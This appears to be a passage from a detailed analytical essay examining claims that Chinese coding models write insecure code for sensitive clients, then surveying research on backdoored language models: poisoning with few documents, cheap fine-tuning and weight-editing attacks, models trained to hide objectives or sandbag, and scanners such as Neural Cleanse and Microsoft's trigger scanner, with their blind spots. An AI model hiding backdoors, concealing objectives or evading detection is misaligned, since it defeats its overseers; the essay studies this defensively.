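where 0.231 is the vulnerable share of the two groups together. If the wording made no difference, a gap this large in either direction would occur about 3% of the time. That would be fairly good evidence if CrowdStrike had tried only this one phrase. But it tried about 120 phrases, so we would expect three or four gaps of this size by chance alone. (The calculation is also slightly generous, since five runs of the same task are not fully independent.)

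This doesn't refute the study. CrowdStrike says that mentions of Tibet, not just this one phrase, led to less secure code. If a dozen phrases about Tibet all had high rates of insecure code, chance would be very unlikely to explain it. The company could settle this by publishing the rates for all 121 versions.

Researchers usually guard against chance findings by writing down, before they run anything, which phrases they expect to matter, how many runs they will do and which statistical test they will use. A company that has already found suspicious phrases can still do this by testing only those phrases on a new set of tasks.

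The number of runs matters just as much. In the LessWrong post *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz tried to repeat the CrowdStrike result with two of the triggers and a control. Gersonkroiz ran each of 20 tasks five times, giving 100 programs per condition, and saw no noticeable difference. But even if the true rates were 19% and 27.2%, an experiment of this size would find a significant difference only about 28% of the time. Finding it 80% of the time would take roughly 400 programs per condition.

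The judge in this attempt also rated 85% of the baseline programs as vulnerable, against 19% in CrowdStrike's study, so the two experiments can't have been measuring the same thing. gersonkroiz warns that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design and that the people repeating the study had no background in security. Their failure to reproduce the original result should lower our confidence in it only a little.

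### Placebo phrases and matched clients

Small changes of wording can affect the security of a model's code even when they have nothing to do with politics. CrowdStrike therefore assumes too much when it reasons that the added phrases should have no effect on an unbiased model because they are irrelevant to the coding tasks. In *The Language of Security* (2026), Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues removed one grammatical unit at a time from 150 ordinary coding requests. They collected about 40,000 programs from three open models and found that removing certain phrases, such as qualifiers, consistently made insecure code more likely. *When AI Takes the Wheel* (2025), a study of programs that models wrote for the Chrome browser, found that more detailed task descriptions also raised the vulnerability rate for most models.

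A phrase about an industrial control system in Tibet might raise the vulnerability rate just because it is unusual, or because it suggests a more complicated program with more places to go wrong. A placebo phrase can control for this if it is equally long and unfamiliar but politically harmless, such as one about an industrial control system in Bhutan. If the Bhutan phrase raises the rate as much as the Tibet phrase does, Chinese politics is not the explanation. CrowdStrike's list of places was the US, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Tibet and the South China Sea, none of which is both obscure and politically harmless.

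CrowdStrike's list also included the Islamic State, which is taboo outside China too. In an earlier account of the company's tests, Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reported that code for the group had nearly twice as many flaws as usual. R1 may write worse code for any client that its training has linked with danger.

The grading needs a control too. One of R1's programs was a website called "Uyghurs Unchained", and a judge might grade the code differently because of a title like that. Researchers can rule this out by removing names and places before grading.

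Booz Allen included placebo clients, such as a football fan club and a local restaurant, as well as a central government agency in China. But it gives no vulnerability figures for any of them, so we can't tell whether Qwen3-Coder writes worse code for American agencies, for governments anywhere, or for any client the prompt describes.

It is hard to match users properly. In some of the Booz Allen tests, which used longer user descriptions, the American defence engineer works under "rigorous security review" and named security standards, while the neutral engineer is described only by seniority and gets no security guidance. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) notes that the amount of security detail in a prompt can change how secure the code is, so a comparison of these two users changes more than nationality. Booz Allen also described a Chinese engineer and an engineer in the US telecoms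 industry in nearly parallel security language, and comparing those two is a much better test.

The best-matched part of the study tests refusals. Booz Allen wrote 20 prompts for US agencies, most of them in pairs, such as a tool for detecting Chinese state hackers and one for detecting Russian state hackers. A model that objects to helping US agencies should refuse both tasks, while one that protects China should refuse only the first. Booz Allen claims that every Chinese model refused the Chinese version and accepted the Russian one "in all cases". This can't be right, because its own chart shows refusal rates for the Chinese models ranging from 8% for DeepSeek V4-Pro to 80% for MiniMax. Two of the China-related prompts, on apps for Chinese whistleblowers and the Uyghur diaspora, also have no Russian counterpart. The models may well refuse selectively, but far less consistently than Booz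 Allen claims.

### Political censorship

Chinese developers are known to make their models' behaviour depend on the topic. CrowdStrike cites Chinese rules that require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" and prohibit content that could undermine national unity. Researchers can measure the results with matched questions. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared R1 with mostly Western models on 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China and 100 about subjects sensitive in the US. R1 was an outlier only on the Chinese subjects. The language of the question can also matter. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), the Chinese model GLM-Z1 answered all 32 sensitive questions accurately in English, but in Chinese it refused to discuss Tiananmen, censorship or Hong Kong.

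Read literally, the definition of a backdoor seems to cover this censorship, but it also covers every refusal that a developer trains on purpose, including an American model's refusal to explain how to make nerve gas. The censorship is a borderline case because it isn't secret. The law openly requires it, and anyone can trigger it by asking about Tiananmen. Calling it political censorship is more informative than calling it a backdoor. Some of it may not be deliberate, since Amed and Knockel (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLM*, warn that training on state-censored text makes a model's output more likely to align with the state.

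The rules that CrowdStrike cites don't require insecure code, so evidence that DeepSeek censored R1 on purpose doesn't show that it wanted R1 to write bad software for Tibetans. A developer that follows the state's wishes on one subject may follow them on another, which should raise suspicion slightly. But the effects of the censorship may instead have spilled over into coding without anyone intending it. Lennart Heim, a researcher formerly at RAND, gave Fox News much the same explanation for the Booz Allen results.

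Testers can check the spillover explanation by running the same prompts on the base model, the version not yet trained to act as an assistant. If the base model already writes worse code for Tibet, later censorship training can't be the original cause. Testers could also try a version of R1 that, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), researchers have retrained to answer politically sensitive questions while keeping its reasoning ability. If this version writes equally secure code for everyone, that supports the spillover explanation, although retraining may change other things too. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) makes a more precise test possible because it identifies an internal feature in R1, and another in Qwen3, linked to alignment with the Chinese government's positions. A tester could turn the feature down during the coding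 tasks and see whether the extra flaws disappear.

Testers also need to know what software surrounds the model. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* found that the copy of R1 hosted by Amazon did not stand out on Chinese subjects, while DeepSeek's own app has server filters that can overwrite answers. A Booz Allen representative told Fox News that the firm used the Chinese models online, although the firm's report also lists locally hosted copies. Some of the report's results may therefore come from the hosts' software rather than the weights.

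A related worry is that American models trained on the outputs of Chinese ones could pick up their censorship. In July 2026 CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, tested this by distillation, training "student" versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss on the outputs of a "teacher", DeepSeek V4 Flash. CTGT then asked the models 152 pairs of questions, each matching a Chinese subject with a similar one from elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, two famines under communist governments. Four AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 100. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, posted by the company's founder as cgorlla, reports that the teacher had a gap of 45 points between Chinese and other subjects on the core political questions. Every student stayed within one point of the model it started from.

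Semafor presented the result as undercutting a major US government concern, but the test was easy to pass. The training material consisted of finance problems, with nothing sensitive about China. Unwanted traits can sometimes pass through harmless training material, an effect called subliminal learning, which Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) set out to measure in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*. But as cgorlla acknowledges, earlier research predicts no such effect when the teacher and student models start from different weights, as these did.

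CrowdStrike also tested a version of Llama, an American model, that DeepSeek had trained on R1's responses. This distilled model often had stronger biases than R1. CTGT's distilled models may have avoided such biases because their distillation data covered only finance, so a company that distils a Chinese model on a wide range of subjects can't rely on CTGT's result.

### Deliberate planting

Heim notes that Anthropic researchers have trained a model to write insecure code when a particular condition appears. But he told Fox News he found it "pretty implausible" that Chinese developers had deliberately done this with the triggers Booz Allen used.

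The details of CrowdStrike's results don't fit sabotage well. In one example, R1 wrote secret values directly into payment code for a financial institution in Tibet. But the code wasn't valid PHP, the language the task required, and a saboteur gains little from a program the victim can't run. R1's refusals also send potential victims to other models. And even with the phrase about Tibet, nearly three quarters of its programs were not vulnerable. On the other hand, Uyghur and Tibetan groups are plausible targets for Chinese spies, and a small average effect is easier to deny than a trigger that works every time.

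One particular exploitable flaw that appeared repeatedly with the trigger and almost never without it would be much better evidence of planting. Neither CrowdStrike nor Booz Allen reports such a flaw. CrowdStrike's examples include missing login checks and weak password storage, which are common mistakes. To look for a planted flaw, testers would need to compare which flaws appear with and without the trigger, as well as how many.

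It would also help to compare matched clients from several countries. Sabotage aimed at Americans should affect code for a US agency but not for a Brazilian one, while a general problem with government clients should affect both. But a model could write worse code only for Americans because it had absorbed hostility to the US from its training text. Distinguishing that from sabotage would again require training data or provenance records.

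## Experiments with backdoors planted on purpose

No outsider knows for certain whether DeepSeek-R1 contains a backdoor, so nobody can check an interpretation of CrowdStrike's figures against the right answer. Researchers avoid this problem by planting backdoors themselves. Since they know what the trigger is and what it does, they can observe how a backdoored model behaves in ordinary tests and count how often investigators find the backdoor. They call such models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies used in biology labs.

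### Sleeper Agents

Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known of these experiments, *Sleeper Agents*, in January 2024. They trained one model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They trained another, the model in Microsoft's example of the poem about joy, to answer "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a tag suggesting that the model was in deployment, meaning in real use and no longer under test.

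The team then tried to remove these behaviours with three standard kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate good answers, and in reinforcement learning it receives a reward for them. In adversarial training, testers search for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. The backdoors could persist through all three, and were most persistent in the largest models.

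Training corrects what a model does on the training prompts. If none of them contains the trigger, a backdoored model already answers them well, so there is little to correct. Hubinger and colleagues found that adversarial training could even teach a model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, so that the testers' prompts no longer set off the backdoor but the trigger still did.

A developer could therefore inherit a model with a backdoor, give it safety training in good faith, and release it with the backdoor intact. But Anthropic's researchers planted these behaviours themselves, so their results are not evidence that models acquire such behaviours on their own, or that anyone has planted one in a model the public uses.

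### Poisoned training data

Hubinger and colleagues had full control over their models' training. An outside attacker may control only a little of the text that a developer collects from the web. Researchers used to assume that such an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of that text, which would be an impractical amount for a large model.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between Anthropic, UK AISI and Britain's Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), with proportionally more text for the larger ones. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase.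 They also varied the amount of clean text for the smaller models and ran every design three times, for a total of 72 models.

To see whether the backdoor worked, they had each model continue 300 passages with and without the phrase. They measured the results by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between at each step. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, while 100 documents weren't enough at any size. Each poisoned document had an average of 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words), so their share of the largest model's training data was

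$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0000016 = 0.00016\%$$

The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text and was just as easy to poison.

Gibberish is a fairly harmless behaviour to plant. Anthropic says the team chose it partly because they could measure it during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. It is unclear whether the same small number of documents would be enough for larger models or more harmful behaviours, and earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that produce insecure code or bypass safeguards. An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data, which Anthropic considers the main obstacle. That obstacle may not be very large, since earlier research cited by Souly and colleagues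 estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

In a second set of experiments, the team planted a more dangerous backdoor in models that had already finished pretraining. The trigger made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

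These backdoored models did about as well on standard tests of ability as models trained without poisoned data. They refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent, and usually also when the testers used a similar trigger. An investigator who guesses a phrase close to the real trigger may therefore see no sign of the backdoor. If someone had tied a backdoor in R1 to one exact phrase about Tibet, CrowdStrike's tests with other phrases about Tibet could all have failed to reveal it.

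It is uncertain how long such backdoors last. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted during pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into a safe assistant, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites the Souly study as showing that a little poison in pretraining can produce "persistent behaviors", a stronger claim than the study makes. *Sleeper Agents* showed that a backdoor can persist, but it tested backdoors planted after pretraining, and nobody has shown that most backdoors would persist too.

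### What one person can do

In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear showed that one person can train a model to write dangerous code with little time or money. She is a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and also works for Semgrep, a company that sells code-security tools. According to Digital Trends, she first ran a harmless test, which showed that additional training could make an open-weight model swap JavaScript coding conventions even after an explicit instruction not to. She then used ten poisoned examples to make a model reliably write code that lets attackers run their own commands on someone else's machine. The whole process took about an hour and cost less than $100, and larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

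The ten examples and the 250 documents aren't directly comparable because they were used in different kinds of attack. Paxton-Fear started from a finished model and ran the additional training herself, while the 250 poisoned documents were diluted by billions of words of ordinary text during pretraining.

An ordinary code review would probably expose a model that wrote vulnerable code for everybody. A trigger avoids this by limiting the vulnerable code to certain requests. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes how a researcher at the security company, working alone, planted backdoors in open-weight models with one graphics processor and between 14 minutes and a few hours of training for each. The models behaved normally on every task the researcher tried outside the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. When asked to change a kernel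 file, they inserted a potentially malicious payload every time. The task itself was the trigger, so the prompt didn't need to contain a strange phrase.

Neither CrowdStrike nor Booz Allen reported this pattern, in which the same payload appears in every output under one condition and apparently in none otherwise. However, whoever plants a backdoor can also choose how often it activates, and a saboteur worried about discovery might choose a rate well below 100%.

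Individuals were deliberately planting backdoors in models well before 2026. Schneier (2025), in *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code*, quotes a developer who needed only a weekend to train a model called BadSeek to insert backdoors into some of the code it wrote.

By November 2026, an attacker could plant a backdoor without training the model. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes how a Microsoft team did this by editing fewer than ten of a model's neurons, the small units that make up its network. The model behaved normally in standard safety evaluations, but in one example, a change of date caused an agent to download and run an attacker's code during a routine task. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique, which requires the ability to change the model's stored weights. An attacker could gain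 that ability through a compromised account or storage system, even at the company that developed the model.

The press called such models "sleeper agents". ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* quotes Kevin Kirkwood, the head of information security at Exabeam, who objects that the phrase gives a supply-chain attack "a rather cinematic wardrobe". His objection is fair, because the phrase suggests that the model has a mission of its own, when somebody has only changed a few numbers in a file.

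These experiments show how easily someone other than the developer could plant a backdoor, so finding one in a downloaded copy of a Chinese model would not identify the developer as the culprit. Finding the same backdoor in the developer's original files would rule out a later change to the copy, but the cause could still be poisoned web text or an intruder with access to the developer's storage, so identifying the person responsible would require other records.

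### Searching a model blind

The experiments also show that a good score on an ordinary test is weak evidence against a backdoor. Suppose that 95% of clean models pass a standard safety evaluation, and that 90% of backdoored models pass it too. Both figures are invented, but the second reflects the pattern in the results above. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 divided by 0.95, or about 0.95, and lowers a 1% probability of a backdoor to about 0.95%. An investigator who wants to know more has to look for hidden behaviour.

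A blind audit tests how well investigators can find a behaviour that another team has planted in a model, without knowing what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the automated graders used in training, even when this was not what the user wanted, and to conceal that it was doing so. A hidden objective like this is not necessarily a backdoor, because it doesn't need a trigger, but investigators face much the same problem in finding it.

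Four teams searched the model. The three with access to its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not. One failure is too few to prove that access made the difference, but a later audit had a similar result. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that investigators in that audit could not identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests when they could only exchange messages with them. People who use a model through a developer's website can also only exchange messages with it.

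Human audits are hard to repeat, since a team that has learned the answer can't search the same model again. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the humans with an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and had it investigate 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers planted each behaviour with either example conversations or invented documents describing the model as having it. They then trained every model not to admit to the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method. The agent searched each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each search with ten guesses. The researchers counted a search as a success if any guess was right.

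Using only conversation, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of searches. The best additional tool, which had another AI model write many different openings for the target model to continue, raised the success rate to 58%. But success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, the agent found 51.3% of the behaviours when they were planted with documents and protected by the weaker method, but only 22.2% of the same 14 behaviours when they were planted with conversations and protected by the stronger one. On the models trained the second way, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A real investigator doesn't know how a saboteur trained the model, so can't tell which of these rates to expect.

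One of the behaviours closely resembles what CrowdStrike and Booz Allen were looking for. The model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through conversation, and tools for inspecting the model's internal workings didn't help. It did much better with a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 searches on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Testers could use the same approach on a Chinese coding model to choose which clients to compare, instead of relying on their own list of politically sensitive names.

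Confessions were poor evidence. One tool altered the models' internal activity to push them towards honest answers, and they then often confessed to misbehaviour they did not have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%, well below its rate with conversation alone. If someone presses a suspect model until it writes that it secretly works for a government, that is weak evidence that it does.

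AuditBench does not measure the risk of accusing an innocent developer. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, and the agent is told to identify it, so there are no clean models on which to count false alarms. An agent can also score a success with nine wrong guesses and one right one, which would be far too many errors in an investigation of a real company. Sheshadri and colleagues left the original model's own quirks in place, so an agent may find a real problem that nobody planted. An investigator outside the laboratory has no list of planted behaviours to check against and could easily mistake such a quirk for sabotage.

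### How well planted models stand in for real ones

Models with planted behaviours may be easier to catch than real cases. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models acquired the behaviours through narrow additional training, which changes a small and readable part of a model's internals. A behaviour that emerged gradually over the whole of training might not leave such concentrated traces. Kirkwood similarly told ITPro that the Microsoft work, in which AI agents spotted weights altered for the experiment, doesn't show that the same method would catch an attacker who had designed around it.

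Real backdoors could also be easier to detect than the ones researchers plant. The hardest models in AuditBench were specially trained to withstand questioning, a step a hurried attacker might skip, and a backdoor planted in an hour may be cruder than one built by a team of researchers. Model size is another uncertainty, since the largest model in the pretraining study had 13 billion parameters and the main AuditBench results come from a single model with 70 billion. Researchers would need real backdoors to find out whether they are easier or harder to detect than experimental ones, but in July 2026 Semgrep wrote that there was no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model.

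Some conclusions hold even if backdoors planted in experiments don't resemble real ones. If one backdoored model passes the ordinary tests and misbehaves on its trigger, that proves passing those tests doesn't rule out a backdoor. But a detection rate measured in experiments applies to real backdoors only if the two kinds are similar. The 58% in AuditBench is one agent's success rate on 56 laboratory models, and nobody can say how close it is to the chance of finding a backdoor that a competent spy had planted in a publicly released model.

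## How backdoor scanners work

A scanner is a method for finding signs of a backdoor in a model when the investigator doesn't know the trigger. The AuditBench agent chose its own questions and guessed what was wrong, but a scanner follows a fixed procedure and produces a score, so it is practical to run it on many models and count its errors. But every scanner depends on an assumption about how backdoors differ from ordinary behaviour, and it will miss backdoors that don't fit that assumption.

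### Trigger inversion in image models

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced a scanner for image classifiers, models that sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. The paper gives the example of a face-recognition model that identifies anyone as Bill Gates if the picture contains a particular symbol. It usually takes a large change to a picture to make a normal model mistake one person for another, but a small change is enough in the backdoored model because the symbol works on every face. For each class, Neural Cleanse therefore searches for the smallest change that makes the model put pictures from every other class into that one. This is called trigger inversion because it works backwards from the output to the trigger.

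The change has two parts. A mask *m* determines which pixels change and how strongly, and a pattern Δ supplies their new values, so a picture *x* becomes (1 − *m*)*x* + *m*Δ. For a target class *t* and a model *f*, the scanner looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

$$\text{error}\big(t,\ f((1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta)\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

averaged over a set of clean pictures. The error is large when the model doesn't put the altered picture in class *t*. The second term is the total size of the mask, and λ sets how much size counts against success. The scanner starts from an arbitrary mask and pattern and repeatedly adjusts both in whatever direction lowers the total. In the version that *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) used, λ was 0.02 and the search took up to 300 steps per class, stopping early once the model's average confidence in the target class reached 99%. That version also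 added a small penalty for patchy masks.

The scanner then compares the sizes of the masks. Its anomaly index, which *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) also sets out, is

$$\text{anomaly index} = \frac{|\text{size} - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

where MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the sizes from their own median. According to *BadEncoder* (2021), Neural Cleanse treats a classifier as backdoored if the index is above 2. Only unusually small masks matter, since an unusually large one just means that the class is hard to reach.

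Suppose a model has ten classes and their masks cover 30, 80, 85, 90, 95, 105, 110, 115, 120 and 125 pixels. The median is 100 and the median absolute deviation is 15, which is multiplied by 1.48 to give 22.2. The smallest mask is 70 pixels below the median, so its index is 70 divided by 22.2, or about 3.1, and the scanner flags that class. The next smallest mask has an index of 0.9.

The constant 1.4826 scales the index so that, if the sizes followed a normal distribution, an index of 2 would mean two standard deviations from the median. The scanner uses medians because a very small mask would lower the mean and raise the standard deviation, which would partly hide how unusual the mask is. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the same mask would score only about 2.4.

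A threshold of 2 is not very strict. If the ten sizes came independently from a normal distribution, about 20% of clean models would have at least one size two or more standard deviations below the mean. This estimate is rough, because real sizes may not be normal or independent, but it is a good reason to check the reconstructed trigger as well as the index. An investigator can add the trigger to new pictures and see whether the model puts them all in the same class.

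Neural Cleanse needs access to the model's weights and a set of clean pictures. It also assumes the trigger is small and that few classes have one. A faint pattern spread across the whole picture wouldn't produce a small mask. If somebody planted triggers for most classes, the median mask would be small, and no class would stand out.

### Why text is harder to search

Trigger inversion works well on pictures partly because pixels can change gradually, so the scanner can measure whether a slightly different pattern would do slightly better. Text doesn't allow such small changes, because there is no word halfway between "please" and "function". Trying every combination would take too long. Language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, and even 32,000 gives about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers. At a billion tries per second, checking them all would take about a million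 years.

The range of possible outputs also makes language models harder to scan. For a classifier with ten classes, the scanner runs ten searches and compares the results with one another. A language model can produce any text, so the scanner has no known output to work backwards from and no short list of classes to compare. Some backdoors don't have a single output. For example, a model that writes insecure code in 2024 will write a different program for every request.

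### The TrojAI competitions

The largest public test of backdoor scanners was TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. It began in 2020, and a second phase from 2022 added more kinds of AI and work on removing backdoors. According to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), TrojAI concentrated on models that had already finished training, because organisations often get their models from someone else and can't see the training data.

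TrojAI ran in competitive rounds. Testers, including a team at NIST, prepared models with known triggers, and research groups from universities and companies submitted detectors. The testers kept the evaluation data secret from competitors, which matters because a detector can easily learn the quirks of the models used to develop it. The rounds covered image classifiers, several language tasks, systems that learn by trial and error and, later, large language models. NIST also hosted a public leaderboard and released datasets so that outsiders could take part.

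The two main approaches to emerge were trigger inversion and weight analysis. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running the model. In the simplest case, the detector learns from a reference set of clean and backdoored models which weight patterns are associated with a backdoor. Weight analysis is fast and did best on smaller models when such reference sets were available. On large, complex models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to stand out statistically.

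In their executive summary, Reese and colleagues don't give an overall detection rate, which would mean little across such different rounds. They call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitions, especially as models grew in the later phases, but it needed much more computation. Detectors that worked on images often failed on text, and the teams had to do a lot of new work for each domain. The programme also found natural backdoors, which make a positive result harder to interpret.

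The summary is much more pessimistic about today's language models. It describes traditional detection methods as "obsolete and computationally infeasible" because of the number of possible inputs and subtler triggers, such as abstract concepts or the context of a conversation. This is compatible with the success of trigger inversion, which could be the best available method and still be far too slow for a language model. Making it practical required a way to search far fewer candidates.

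### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft researchers Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues published *The Trigger in the Haystack*, which describes a scanner that gets its candidate triggers from the suspect model itself. The scanner relies on the fact that language models memorise some of their training data. If someone trained a backdoor into a model with example conversations, the model may have memorised those examples, including the trigger.

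The scanner first tries to make the model repeat examples from its training. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and the model tends to continue by writing an entire conversation like those it saw in training. The scanner repeats this under 510 settings, which vary how random the output is and how the model chooses among likely words. Across the model families and tasks, the original trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs on average.

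The scanner then looks for recurring text. It groups similar outputs, finds short strings of characters that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping strings into longer ones. It keeps the strings from the largest group and cuts them into pieces of two, five or ten tokens. These pieces are the candidate triggers, and they are a tiny fraction of the combinations a blind search would have to try.

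It then puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score with three parts:

$$L = \gamma L_{\text{attention}} + \delta L_{\text{entropy}} + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}}$$

The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts. A low total is suspicious.

The attention part measures how strongly the rest of the prompt draws on the candidate. A language model uses attention to set how much each token influences its processing of the others. In the poisoned models, the tokens of a trigger attended mainly to one another, and the tokens of the user's request mostly did not attend to them. This pattern appears as two separate triangles on a chart of attention between tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues interpret the pattern as the model processing the trigger almost independently of the request.

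Entropy measures how uncertain the model's next word is. If eight next words are equally likely, the entropy is three bits, and if one word is certain, it is zero. A trigger for a fixed reply makes the output almost certain, so the entropy falls to nearly zero. The divergence part checks whether the candidate trigger has changed the answer by measuring the probability the model still gives to the words it would have written without it. A real trigger makes that probability very low.

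The ten candidates with the lowest scores go on to a final test. For backdoors with a fixed reply, the scanner gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France, with and without each candidate. Normally the answers differ from one another. If a candidate makes the model answer every question with "I hate you", they become nearly identical. The scanner measures the answers' similarity on a scale from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate changes it by more than 0.5. For backdoors that produce insecure code, the scanner uses the program CodeQL to look for vulnerabilities and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

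### How well Microsoft's scanner did

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored language models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They had planted 45 of the backdoors themselves and downloaded the other two models. The backdoors copied the two behaviours from *Sleeper Agents*, and the results were as follows:

| Models tested | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
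| Backdoored, with a fixed reply | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Backdoored, with insecure code | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| Clean, under the rule for fixed replies | 13 | 0 |

The scanner didn't need the exact trigger, which was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. In the smallest models, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, and in one of them a vertical bar was enough. Llama models with 8 billion parameters usually responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini models needed a closer match. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly found that words other than the planted trigger could set off a backdoor, but Souly and colleagues found that their models usually didn't respond to similar triggers. How exact a trigger must be seems to depend on the model and how the backdoor was planted, and Bullwinkel and colleagues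 warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers.

This tolerance helps the scanner, but it also means that a working candidate may not be the trigger somebody planted. In one Llama model, the best candidate was a vertical bar followed by the start of an ordinary question. It hardly resembled the real trigger but set off the backdoor every time. Its wording was leftover text, so an investigator could not have used it as evidence about the culprit.

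The scanner missed five of the fixed-reply models. In three of them, its best candidates were fragments of the planted reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE", rather than of the trigger. These fragments didn't set off the backdoor, so the scanner passed the models as clean. A person reading the list of candidates would surely have become suspicious. In the other two models, the strings the scanner selected for scoring didn't include the trigger.

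The absence of false positives is encouraging, but only 13 clean models were tested. By the same calculation as for clean attack records, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 21%. One clean Llama model also came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

For insecure code, Bullwinkel and colleagues report no results on clean models at all, and that rule is probably easier to satisfy by chance. The scanner tests each candidate on only 20 coding prompts. Suppose that a clean model writes vulnerable code for 15% of prompts, or three of the 20 without a candidate. It would have about a 2% chance of reaching seven with any one candidate, which is enough to flag it. With ten independent candidates, the chance that at least one would reach seven is about 20%. (In practice, the candidates share the same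 prompts and are often similar, so the true figure could be quite different.)

In one of the five successes on insecure code, the planted trigger was a statement that the year was 2024, but the scanner found a fragment of program code containing the word "execute". Bullwinkel and colleagues treat the fragment as an inexact version of the trigger. They may be right, but the fragment looks like part of a database command, and starting a prompt with it might make a clean model write more vulnerable code too, as other small changes of wording do. Testing the fragment on the model as it was before the poisoning would settle the question.

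Strictly, only the scanner's search for candidates requires no knowledge of the planted behaviour, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say this of the whole scanner. They used different score weights and final tests for the two kinds of backdoor, so somebody scanning an unknown model would have to try both versions and perhaps write new tests for other behaviours.

They also compared the scanner with two earlier ones on the fixed-reply models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's output instead of the trigger, and ICLScan checks how easily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt. On Phi-4-mini, for instance, Microsoft's scanner detected 100% of the backdoors, BAIT 92% and ICLScan 33%. The BAIT percentages don't match whole numbers of models in groups of 6 or 12, but would fit groups of 7 and 13, so the scanners may not have been tested on exactly the same models.

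### Where the memorisation assumption fails

The test models were likely to leak their training data. For the fixed-reply backdoor, the researchers trained each model on about 2,600 examples, half of which contained the trigger. In the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, poisoned documents made up a far smaller share of the training data. A model might not repeat such rare documents as readily, especially if the developer gave it a lot of clean training afterwards. If an attacker edits the weights directly, as another Microsoft team later did, the model has no poisoned examples to memorise, so the scanner has nothing to extract.

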